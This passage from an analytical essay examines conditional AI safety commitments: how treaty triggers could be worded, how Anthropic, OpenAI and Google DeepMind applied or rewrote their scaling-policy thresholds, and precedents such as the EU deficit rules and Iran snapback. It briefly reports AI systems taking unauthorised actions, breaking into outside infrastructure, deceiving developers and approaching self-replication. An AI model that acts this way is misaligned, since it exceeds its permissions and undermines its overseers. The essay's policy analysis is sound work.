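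Even if the parties to a treaty accepted every figure in this trial, whether the treaty's trigger fired would depend on how they had worded it. A trigger that required a significant increase in the share of novices completing all three core tasks would not have fired. One based on keeping cells alive, counting only people who attended nearly every session, would have fired, because 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it. A trigger that fired unless the developer could rule out a doubling of success would also have fired.

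In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, novices with AI did far better than those without it on biology tasks done at a computer. One of the laboratory trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), notes that an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving problems in their own specialities. Knowing what to do in a laboratory is evidently different from being able to do it by hand. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial said YouTube helped them more than any single AI model did.

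The laboratory evidence is better but slow to gather. Four new leading models came out during the trial. It cost $1.9 million, which is little for a large developer, but it took four people more than a year. A METR proposal is to run such trials about every six months to check whether the quick tests are still informative. A model released just after one trial began would not be tested until the next one six months later, and the result would take about two more months. According to the proposal, this delay is tolerable only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

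A survey that accompanied the trial shows how much a shared result can narrow disagreement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts for the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts, 26 of the 65 who replied again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread narrowed noticeably.

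The respondents' median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 1.3% if half the people with AI completed the core tasks in a future trial, and 0.3% if only 5% did. All the groups agreed that better results for novices would mean more danger, so an agreed trigger seems possible. But a tenfold increase in success raised the median estimate only about fourfold, and the optimist in the worked example needs a twentyfold increase. The comparison is loose because the outbreak question covers a different harm, but it suggests that one impressive biology result may not be enough.

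### Measuring how much research AI does

Tests of research ability are also becoming harder to design. In early 2025, Painter said that METR had built a set of AI research tasks that took people eight hours. The best models already did about as well as people did in their first two hours, and he expected models to master tasks of this length soon. He suggested that triggers for automated research might have to rely on how much developers use AI in their work.

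Research is worth watching so closely because it affects every other danger. If AI can improve itself, a developer can no longer put a limit on what its models will be able to do in a few months. Even someone who worries only about biological weapons therefore has a reason to care about this trigger.

A trigger based on AI's share of research may give very little warning, though. Suppose AI does its share almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI's share is 50%, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times. If the trigger is set at 90%, the next five percentage points would double the speed. This simple model ignores other limits, such as the time experiments take, so the real acceleration would probably be smaller.

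The parties would also have to agree on how to measure AI's share of the work. AI might write nearly all of a company's code while people still choose the experiments and interpret the results, so an optimist could reasonably object that counting lines of code overstates AI's share of the research. More direct measures of AI's contribution are harder to verify. The AI Futures Project's test, whether a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI, depends on a choice that no company has to make. If the trigger depended on who led a project, a company could avoid it by having an employee sign off on plans that AI had written.

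### Recorded incidents

Incidents are the evidence most likely to persuade optimists who trust AI, and European law already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious ones. The European Commission counts cyberattacks related to a model, theft of its parameters, and a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control as serious incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, had also reviewed recent incidents and the automation of AI research.

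A trigger based on the number of reported incidents can punish the wrong developer. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents a year. One monitors its models closely and notices 18, while the other notices four. A trigger set at ten reports would restrict only the careful developer, and both would learn to monitor less closely. A safer trigger would depend on the severity of a single incident and use harms that outsiders can see.

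The parties may still disagree about what caused the harm. After an attack by AI agents like the one in the summer of 2026, an optimist might blame poor security or careless instructions instead of the model. A treaty could name the investigators in advance and state what they must establish, for instance that nobody had told the agents to attack. This would not help if the first serious incident was the catastrophe, which is the main reason a pessimist would want an earlier trigger as well.

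### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires even though no catastrophe is coming. In the worked example, each party loses 100 units to a false alarm. A missed alarm occurs when a catastrophe is coming and the trigger doesn't fire in time. It adds 5,000 units to each party's expected loss, because the constraint would have halved the chance of losing 10,000.

Each mistake is equally bad for both parties, but they expect mistakes at very different rates. For example, the capability trigger from the earlier sections has a warning probability of 80%. The optimist who doubts that powerful AI is coming gave it a 2% chance of firing, and the pessimist gave it 50%.

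| Expected loss from | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1.9 | 42 |
| Missed alarms | 1 | 100 |

The optimist expects to lose about twice as much from false alarms as from missed ones, so it will push for a trigger that is harder to set off. The pessimist expects to lose more than twice as much from missed alarms as from false ones, so it will push for one that is easier to set off. They could disagree about this even if they agreed about how the test works.

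The optimist will also tolerate fewer false alarms, and it no longer gains from signing once it puts the chance of firing at 4%. The pessimist could accept any chance of firing for this trigger, because its expected benefit of 400 units is more than the 100 it would lose by complying.

Outside the example, a false alarm mostly hurts the company that sets off the trigger, along with its investors and customers, while a missed alarm could hurt everyone, including people in countries that never signed the agreement. Governments with a leading AI company to protect will hear much more about false alarms than missed ones, as the French and German position on the EU's threshold suggests.

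### Combining triggers

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses compute only to decide which models to test, so the cost of testing falls on developers that can afford it. A trial like Active Site's would be a small expense for a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, but a university laboratory could not afford one for each of its models.

The AI Act combines the measures differently, by using compute to decide who bears the burden of proof. Above the threshold, the law presumes that a model is highly capable, and a developer that disagrees has to make its case to the Commission. Below it, the Commission can still classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. This lets regulators deal with a small model distilled from a dangerous one, if somebody notices it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able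 to evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

An agreement can also combine a capability trigger with an incident trigger. The optimist who trusts AI is the hardest party to satisfy, because it puts the chance of a capability trigger firing at 90%. It puts the chance for an incident trigger at 1%, while the pessimist puts it at 20%. The table compares four designs for these two parties, assuming that the two triggers fire independently.

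| Design | Warning probability | Net result for the optimist who trusts AI | Net result for the pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint starts after a capability test | 80% | −86 | +350 |
| Constraint starts after an incident | 40% | +1 | +180 |
| Constraint starts after either | 88% | −86 | +380 |
| Capability test brings monitoring and preparation, and an incident brings the constraint | 60% | +1.1 | +280 |

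Under the last design, monitoring and preparation are assumed to cost each party 1 unit and to raise the incident trigger's warning probability from 40% to 60%, as in the previous section. Both parties then do better than with the incident trigger alone. The optimist still expects the capability test to fire but no longer minds much, because the test now leads only to monitoring by an auditor and some planning.

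The optimist only narrowly prefers signing. It would refuse if the first stage imposed a burden of more than about 2.2 units, so pessimists would have to resist adding demanding safeguards to that stage. They would also get less protection than from a capability trigger that starts the full constraint. An optimist who doubts that powerful AI is coming would accept that stronger version, so it is worth finding out which kind of optimist is negotiating before choosing what to measure.

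## What AI companies did when their own triggers came near

Most evidence on how AI triggers work in practice comes from safety policies that companies wrote for themselves. Because the companies chose to adopt these policies and outsiders mostly can't enforce them, the policies tell us little about how a reluctant optimist would behave under a treaty. They are still the best evidence on what people do when a model approaches a trigger they wrote earlier.

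A company nearing a threshold it set for itself can apply the safeguard it promised, change what counts as reaching the threshold, or change what it must do afterwards.

### The structure of Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered existing models. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards would apply once a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to know which safeguards would suit models several generations away. If the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI explains.

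Anthropic also had to test often enough to detect that a model was approaching the next level before it got there. It measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the training method. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the original approach as testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of other improvements, with a sixfold buffer. If the warning threshold is a sixth of the dangerous level, a model just below the threshold can grow fourfold before the next test and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

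Anthropic hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade outsiders too, including optimists about the risk, by producing evidence it could show to rivals and governments. It also hoped that by the time the hardest safeguards were due, the world would see the danger clearly enough to help.

Anthropic made the first big revision to its policy in October 2024. It reviewed the policy's first year and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that the tests in one field weren't designed around the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, because its methods couldn't predict abilities precisely enough to set one.

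A more important change concerned *autonomous replication and adaptation*, roughly a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. Anthropic's original policy required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for a model with this ability. From October 2024 the policy required only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered needed ASL-3.

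### The stricter safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because the biological risk fell in Karnofsky's grey zone. The new safeguards included tighter security around the model's weights, as well as classifiers, AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says that it could do this alone at reasonable cost and that the policy pushed it to build better classifiers.

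On 14 May, about a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. The standard had excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft. The argument is plausible, but when a company changes a standard days before it has to comply, outsiders can't easily tell whether the standard was wrong or just hard to meet.

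By early 2026 a trigger for automated AI research was also close. If a model could fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic would have to set out the main risks of the model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on those risks anyway. This precaution was relatively easy to take because it didn't delay the model's release.

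### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The old one, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the stricter measures unilaterally.

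Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were ambiguous, especially in biology, which made it hard to convince anyone else that a threshold had been crossed. Second, governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little traction at the US federal level. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

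Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing the promise openly was better than keeping it in name only, though neither option protects anyone.

The worked example helps show why acting alone is less attractive. Suppose five companies each create a fifth of the risk, and only one adopts the constraint, which halves its own share. This removes a tenth of the total risk, which a pessimist values at 0.10 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 100 units, the same amount the company gives up. With ten companies, the benefit is only 50 units, and it is smaller still if customers move to less careful rivals. Anthropic already faced this problem in 2023, but it had since become less hopeful that governments would help in time.

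Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, listing goals against which it grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months on the danger from its models. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other developers are creating anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

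### A threshold redefined and then met

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The version of 29 April gave the trust more power over outside reviews. The others changed or clarified the thresholds. The Risk Report of August 2026 lists the most recent changes.

In May Anthropic revised its threshold for models that could help make new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In February, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires that the model be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19. A model probably has to provide more help to meet the new threshold, though the potential harm can be smaller.

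The trigger for automated AI research changed more. In February it was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace at which AI improves, not researchers' productivity, since doubling productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic was still using its threshold in November. A model meets that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly caused in large part by automation and likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic compares this pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help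 from AI, and with the pace it would otherwise expect.

Suppose computation and efficiency each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years at that pace gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, so progress has doubled when effective compute grows 81-fold in one year. If better funding had already raised the pace to fifteenfold before AI contributed much, the threshold under the new definition would be 15 × 15 = 225-fold, while a baseline fixed in the past would have kept it at 81-fold. The new definition better isolates AI's effect on research, which Anthropic says it wanted to capture. But it can also delay the trigger, and it requires a difficult judgement about what caused a change in pace.

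In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. No current measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR also agreed that the models of that date posed little catastrophic risk.

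On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told US financial regulators that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two judgments are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second the company's research as a whole. Waiting for test results would have meant acting late, since the research behind a model happens well before the model can be tested. But as Zinner points out, outsiders can't check the decision properly because Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts.

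Anthropic's own plan now requires it, among other things, to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it had already met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to look for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The recommendations for the whole industry are harder to meet, and include making a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic never committed to meeting those alone, but by 30 November it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

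### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies after Anthropic did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each main type of danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

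In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but added monitoring and other safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it took a similar approach to cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, and that it was pausing some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold roughly when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development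 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-in and Astra's possible capabilities as reasons for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller ones continued. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), new monitoring increased the computing power required by about 20%. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its most powerful cyber tools to selected testers.

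These were real sacrifices, but they fell short of a complete halt. OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, so it is unclear whether its framework required a halt. OpenAI was also rewriting that framework at the time.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets alert thresholds below the capability levels the company considers dangerous. These thresholds serve the same purpose as Anthropic's original buffer. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It responded with measures such as more frequent testing and additional safeguards, but did not declare that either model had reached the dangerous level.

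### Promises that depend on rivals

All three companies have made some of their promises depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the reduction, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

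These conditions may provide less protection than they seem to. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 10%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to stop only 20% and still be more careful than the rival. It could also argue that overall risk had barely risen, since criminals could already use the other model. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

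Anthropic had a similar clause from October 2024, a footnote that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that it might adopt the measures only if other companies did too.

In the appendix on competitors to version 3.0, Anthropic approached this the other way round. It sets out when rivals' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more:

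- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures match theirs.
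- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither of the first two cases requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when a pessimist would worry most. The condition that every competitor be careful is also hard to meet. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of meeting it, the chance that all five did would be about 33% (0.8⁵).

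Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Under the older clauses, a company that knew little about its rivals had to keep its safeguards, because it could loosen them only with evidence that a rival was careless. Under the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay when it lacks information. Better verification of companies' conduct would therefore make the newer promise much stronger.

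### How the cases compare

| Date | Company | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Ability to self-replicate now requires more tests instead of stricter safeguards | Rewritten |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 begins, about a week after a change to its security standard | Applied, partly rewritten |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Two models reach alert thresholds and the company adds precautions | Applied early |
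| July 2025 and February 2026 | OpenAI | Models treated as High for biology and then cyberattacks | Applied |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to pause removed | Rewritten |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | Thresholds for research and new weapons redefined | Reinterpreted |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra may be Critical, so some training stops | Applied in part, rewrite under way |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Research threshold met and the company's own plan applies | Applied, but already rewritten |

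The May 2025 case counts mainly as applied because the classifiers, the most important protection against biological misuse, were deployed with the model. The February 2026 change counts as a rewrite, even though ASL-4 was mostly undefined, because the general promise not to continue without adequate safeguards was clear enough and Anthropic removed it before a model reached the level where keeping it would have been hardest.

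The research threshold is the most debatable case. Four months after redefining it, Anthropic declared that it had met the new version, without waiting for a model that clearly did. This counts against the suspicion that the company changed the definition to avoid reaching the threshold. But the stricter obligation had gone by then, so the declaration required much less of the company than it might have under the 2025 policy.

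Companies usually applied safeguards in response to inconclusive results rather than proof of danger. They also seem to have kept cheap safeguards more reliably than expensive ones, although there are only a few cases and OpenAI's extra monitoring was not cheap.

### The charge of broken promises

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic implemented ASL-3 and developed modestly stronger safeguards. But he objects that the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic won't. The effect on other companies could be more damaging than the change at Anthropic itself, since one of the policy's aims was to encourage rivals to adopt similar standards.

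Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document, and that it publishes each new version with a list of changes. Its defenders can add that the 2024 footnote already allowed weaker safeguards in some circumstances. But the summary at the front of the 2025 policy stated the commitment without that exception, and many readers would have assumed there was none. The obligation had not yet fallen due, so "broken" is too strong a word. Still, although Anthropic had the right to amend the policy, anyone who had trusted the company to pause lost the protection they were counting on.

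Anthropic has also paused training without having promised to. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it believed AI couldn't be built safely. He may be sincere, but the decision depends on the company's own judgement, so a rival or a government has no trigger to check.

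### Retroactive if-then commitments

Some critics think the companies' triggers have already fired, or would have if people had written them earlier. They argue that a sensible observer in, say, 2020 might have wanted to halt AI development once models deceived their developers, broke into outside systems or did a large share of AI research. By late 2026 all three had happened to some extent. The critics conclude that people should now honour the commitments they would have made then, because otherwise each generation will get used to the latest danger and move the threshold again.

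The argument is useful against gradual drift, but it relies on imagined promises, and earlier observers could be wrong. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model very weak by today's standards, because it feared misuse. Few people now think such a model needs strict safeguards. If every past fear became binding, developers would have to stop for dangers that turned out to be small.

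Anthropic's trigger for self-replication is better evidence because the company wrote it down. It later decided that the ability it described did not require ASL-3. A critic can see this as the drift that retroactive commitments are meant to prevent, while Anthropic can reply that it had learned more about the threat. The two explanations are hard to tell apart unless the original policy states why the company chose the trigger and what evidence would justify changing it. Parties to a treaty could agree on those reasons and that evidence before either knows whom a later change would favour.

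## Why parties break conditional promises and what could hold them

Signing an if-then obligation takes very little sacrifice, but carrying it out once the trigger fires may take a great deal. Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if it is a party's best choice when the party makes it but not when the party has to carry it out. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise fell due, which suggests that even a party that takes the risk seriously can face this problem.

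### When an optimist keeps its promise

In the worked example, the optimist who doubts that powerful AI is coming puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% when it signs and at 4% once the trigger has fired. The constraint is then worth 0.04 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 200 units to it. If complying still means giving up 100 units, it complies out of self-interest. If the sacrifice has grown to 300 units, it does 100 units better by *reneging*, which means failing to perform an obligation, or rewriting it, once performance is due. Only a penalty of more than 100 units would then make complying the better choice.

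A model capable enough to trigger a promised pause is probably also worth a lot of money, so the pause could easily become more expensive at about the time it falls due.

The optimist who expects powerful AI but thinks it will be safe is harder to hold to a promise, because it expected the trigger all along and barely changes its estimate of the risk when the trigger occurs. It would have signed only in return for something else, such as a payment, and it breaks the promise at either cost unless the penalty is large.

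| Party, after the trigger has fired | Chance of catastrophe | Value of the constraint | If complying costs 100 | If complying costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist who doubted that powerful AI was coming | 4% | 200 | Complies | Reneges unless the penalty exceeds 100 |
| Optimist who thinks powerful AI is safe | 0.09% | 4 | Reneges unless the penalty exceeds 96 | Reneges unless the penalty exceeds 296 |
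| Pessimist | 16% | 800 | Complies | Complies |

Penalties are much easier to agree on before the trigger fires. Suppose the optimist, who doubts that powerful AI is coming, thinks costs of 100 and 300 are equally likely. A penalty would force it to comply in the expensive case, at a loss of 100 units. It sees only a 1% chance (0.02 × 0.5) of that case, so its expected loss from accepting the penalty is 1 unit. The pessimist sees a 25% chance of that case and would gain 800 − 300 = 500 units from the optimist's compliance, so the penalty is worth 125 units to it, and it could compensate the optimist many times over. If the parties wait until the trigger has fired and the cost is 300, the optimist will want at least 100 units to accept the penalty.

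According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), parties commit when they bind themselves so that reneging is impossible or very costly, and the commitment is credible if others believe they will follow through. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not exploit an overwhelming lead in AI. It similarly distinguishes measures that work through costs from "foreclosure guarantees", which take the option away.

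The most familiar reason to keep a promise is that breaking it damages one's reputation. But *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that this deters parties only if they are patient and others can monitor their behaviour accurately. A government that expects AI to settle the balance of power within the next two years has little reason to be patient.

### Four triggers outside AI

**The EU deficit rules.** Governments that share the euro adopted the Stability and Growth Pact in the 1990s to stop one another from borrowing too much. A deficit above 3% of GDP would start a procedure that could end in sanctions. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005) describes how Germany, which had pushed hardest for the pact, came close to facing sanctions under it. Germany and France exceeded the limit in 2002. In November 2003 the European Commission, which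 monitors national budgets, asked the Council, where the governments vote, to take the last step before sanctions.

The Council failed to reach the required majority. Neither country could vote on its own formal notice, but each could support the other, and governments that expected to break the limit themselves supported both. The Council then suspended the procedures and gave the two countries until 2005 to comply. Its terms were only slightly easier than the Commission's. France, for example, had to cut its deficit by 0.8% of GDP instead of 1%. Dutzler and Hable conclude that the governments objected mainly to moving closer to sanctions. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) that the Council had broken its own rules by suspending the procedures this way. But the court could not overturn the failed vote, because without a majority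 there was no decision to overturn.

**The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings budget cuts.** In 1985 the US Congress set a limit on the federal deficit that would fall from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit, the president had to order automatic spending cuts, half of them from defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) quotes Phil Gramm, who co-wrote the law, as saying that the aim was to force a compromise by threatening the cuts, never to make them.

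The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took full effect. *Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) reports that Congress replaced the second round, of $20 billion, with a budget agreement and shrank the third from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion. Congress also postponed the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. By October 1990 the forecast deficit was $147.3 billion against a target of $64 billion, and the law required cuts of about a third in the programmes it covered. Congress and President George H. W. Bush abandoned the fixed targets rather than make those cuts. The threat of cuts helped to produce a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, but nobody was willing to carry out the threat once the cuts had become so large.

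In 2017 the World Bank sold pandemic bonds to raise money for the poorest countries in case of a pandemic. The investors were in effect optimists about disease. They earned 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points a year above a standard interest rate, Gulf Times reported, but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* (2020) lists them, including 250 deaths in the countries covered, a wait of twelve weeks from the start of the outbreak, and exponential growth in cases.

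AIR Worldwide, the outside firm that did the calculations, announced on 17 April 2020 that COVID-19 had met all the conditions for a payout from the World Bank's pandemic bonds. Ten days later the bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries. Investors could not withhold the money because the bank already held it. The scheme's weakness was that its conditions took almost four months to be met. The bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases by then, though countries that test few people also report few cases. The bank did not renew the scheme.

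**The return of UN sanctions on Iran.** Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* allowed any state in the agreement to report "significant non-performance" by another. Under this arrangement, which diplomats call "snapback", sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one worried member could bring the sanctions back.

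The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later resumed prohibited activities. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day countdown in August 2025, citing a stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China objected but could not block the sanctions.

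| Case | Who decided that the trigger had fired | What could stop the consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU deficit rules, 2003 | Governments, advised by the Commission | A minority of governments | No sanctions |
| US budget cuts, 1985–1990 | A congressional official, later the president's budget office | A new law | Some small cuts, no very large ones |
| Pandemic bonds, 2020 | An outside firm | Nothing, for money already paid in | Full payment, but late |
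| Sanctions on Iran, 2025 | Any state in the agreement | A Council vote without a veto | Sanctions returned, but some states deny it |

In these four cases, the consequence followed most reliably when the party facing it had the least power to stop it. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the sums at stake varied enormously.

### An outside body that declares the trigger met

An optimist has its own reason to want an independent judge. If the pessimist could declare that the trigger had fired, the optimist might have to pause over a danger it didn't believe in. An optimist that expects an honest test to find nothing gives up little by letting a neutral body run it. A neutral body also makes it harder for a developer to influence its own test results, as a buyer can influence the results that count in an earn-out.

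In the EU in 2003, the Commission could judge but not act, so the governments could ignore its judgement. The American law gave more power to the Comptroller General, who heads the audit office of Congress, by requiring the president to follow the Comptroller General's findings. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official of the legislature could not compel the president to act, and Congress then gave the task of judging to the president's own budget office. A treaty that let an international body order a company to stop training could face similar objections in national courts.

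The parties can also manipulate what the body measures. The 1985 law relied on a forecast made each August, so the government could improve the figure by selling assets or delaying payments. A developer that knew the date of a test could postpone the riskiest part of its training until afterwards.

An AI inspector would also need continued access to models and data centres. Iran restricted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) so much that the agency could no longer give assurances that the country's nuclear programme was peaceful. The three European governments cited this as one of Iran's violations. An AI treaty could go further and make refusing access enough by itself to trigger a pause, so that a party couldn't avoid one by shutting inspectors out.

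### Automatic effect unless the parties vote to stop it

Suppose twelve governments have one vote each, and seven of them want to impose a sanction. If the sanction needs a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, it fails. If the default is reversed, so that the sanction takes effect unless eight governments vote against it, it goes ahead, because only five will.

An optimistic party that doubts powerful AI is coming can accept such a default because it expects the trigger never to fire, and because the rule also binds its rivals. It will worry more about being unable to stop a false alarm. To reassure it, the parties could let the obligation lapse if a second test, run by different people, found no danger.

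The EU reversed its voting rule in this way after its debt crisis. In July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. A European Commission document put the fine for Spain at about €2.2 billion in principle. Any fine the Commission proposed would have been final unless two-thirds of the finance ministers opposed it (Gros 2016, *The second death of the Stability Pact*). But the Commission cancelled both fines, so the new voting rule made no difference. The commissioner responsible, Pierre Moscovici, said the public would not have understood "even symbolic" sanctions, according to DW.

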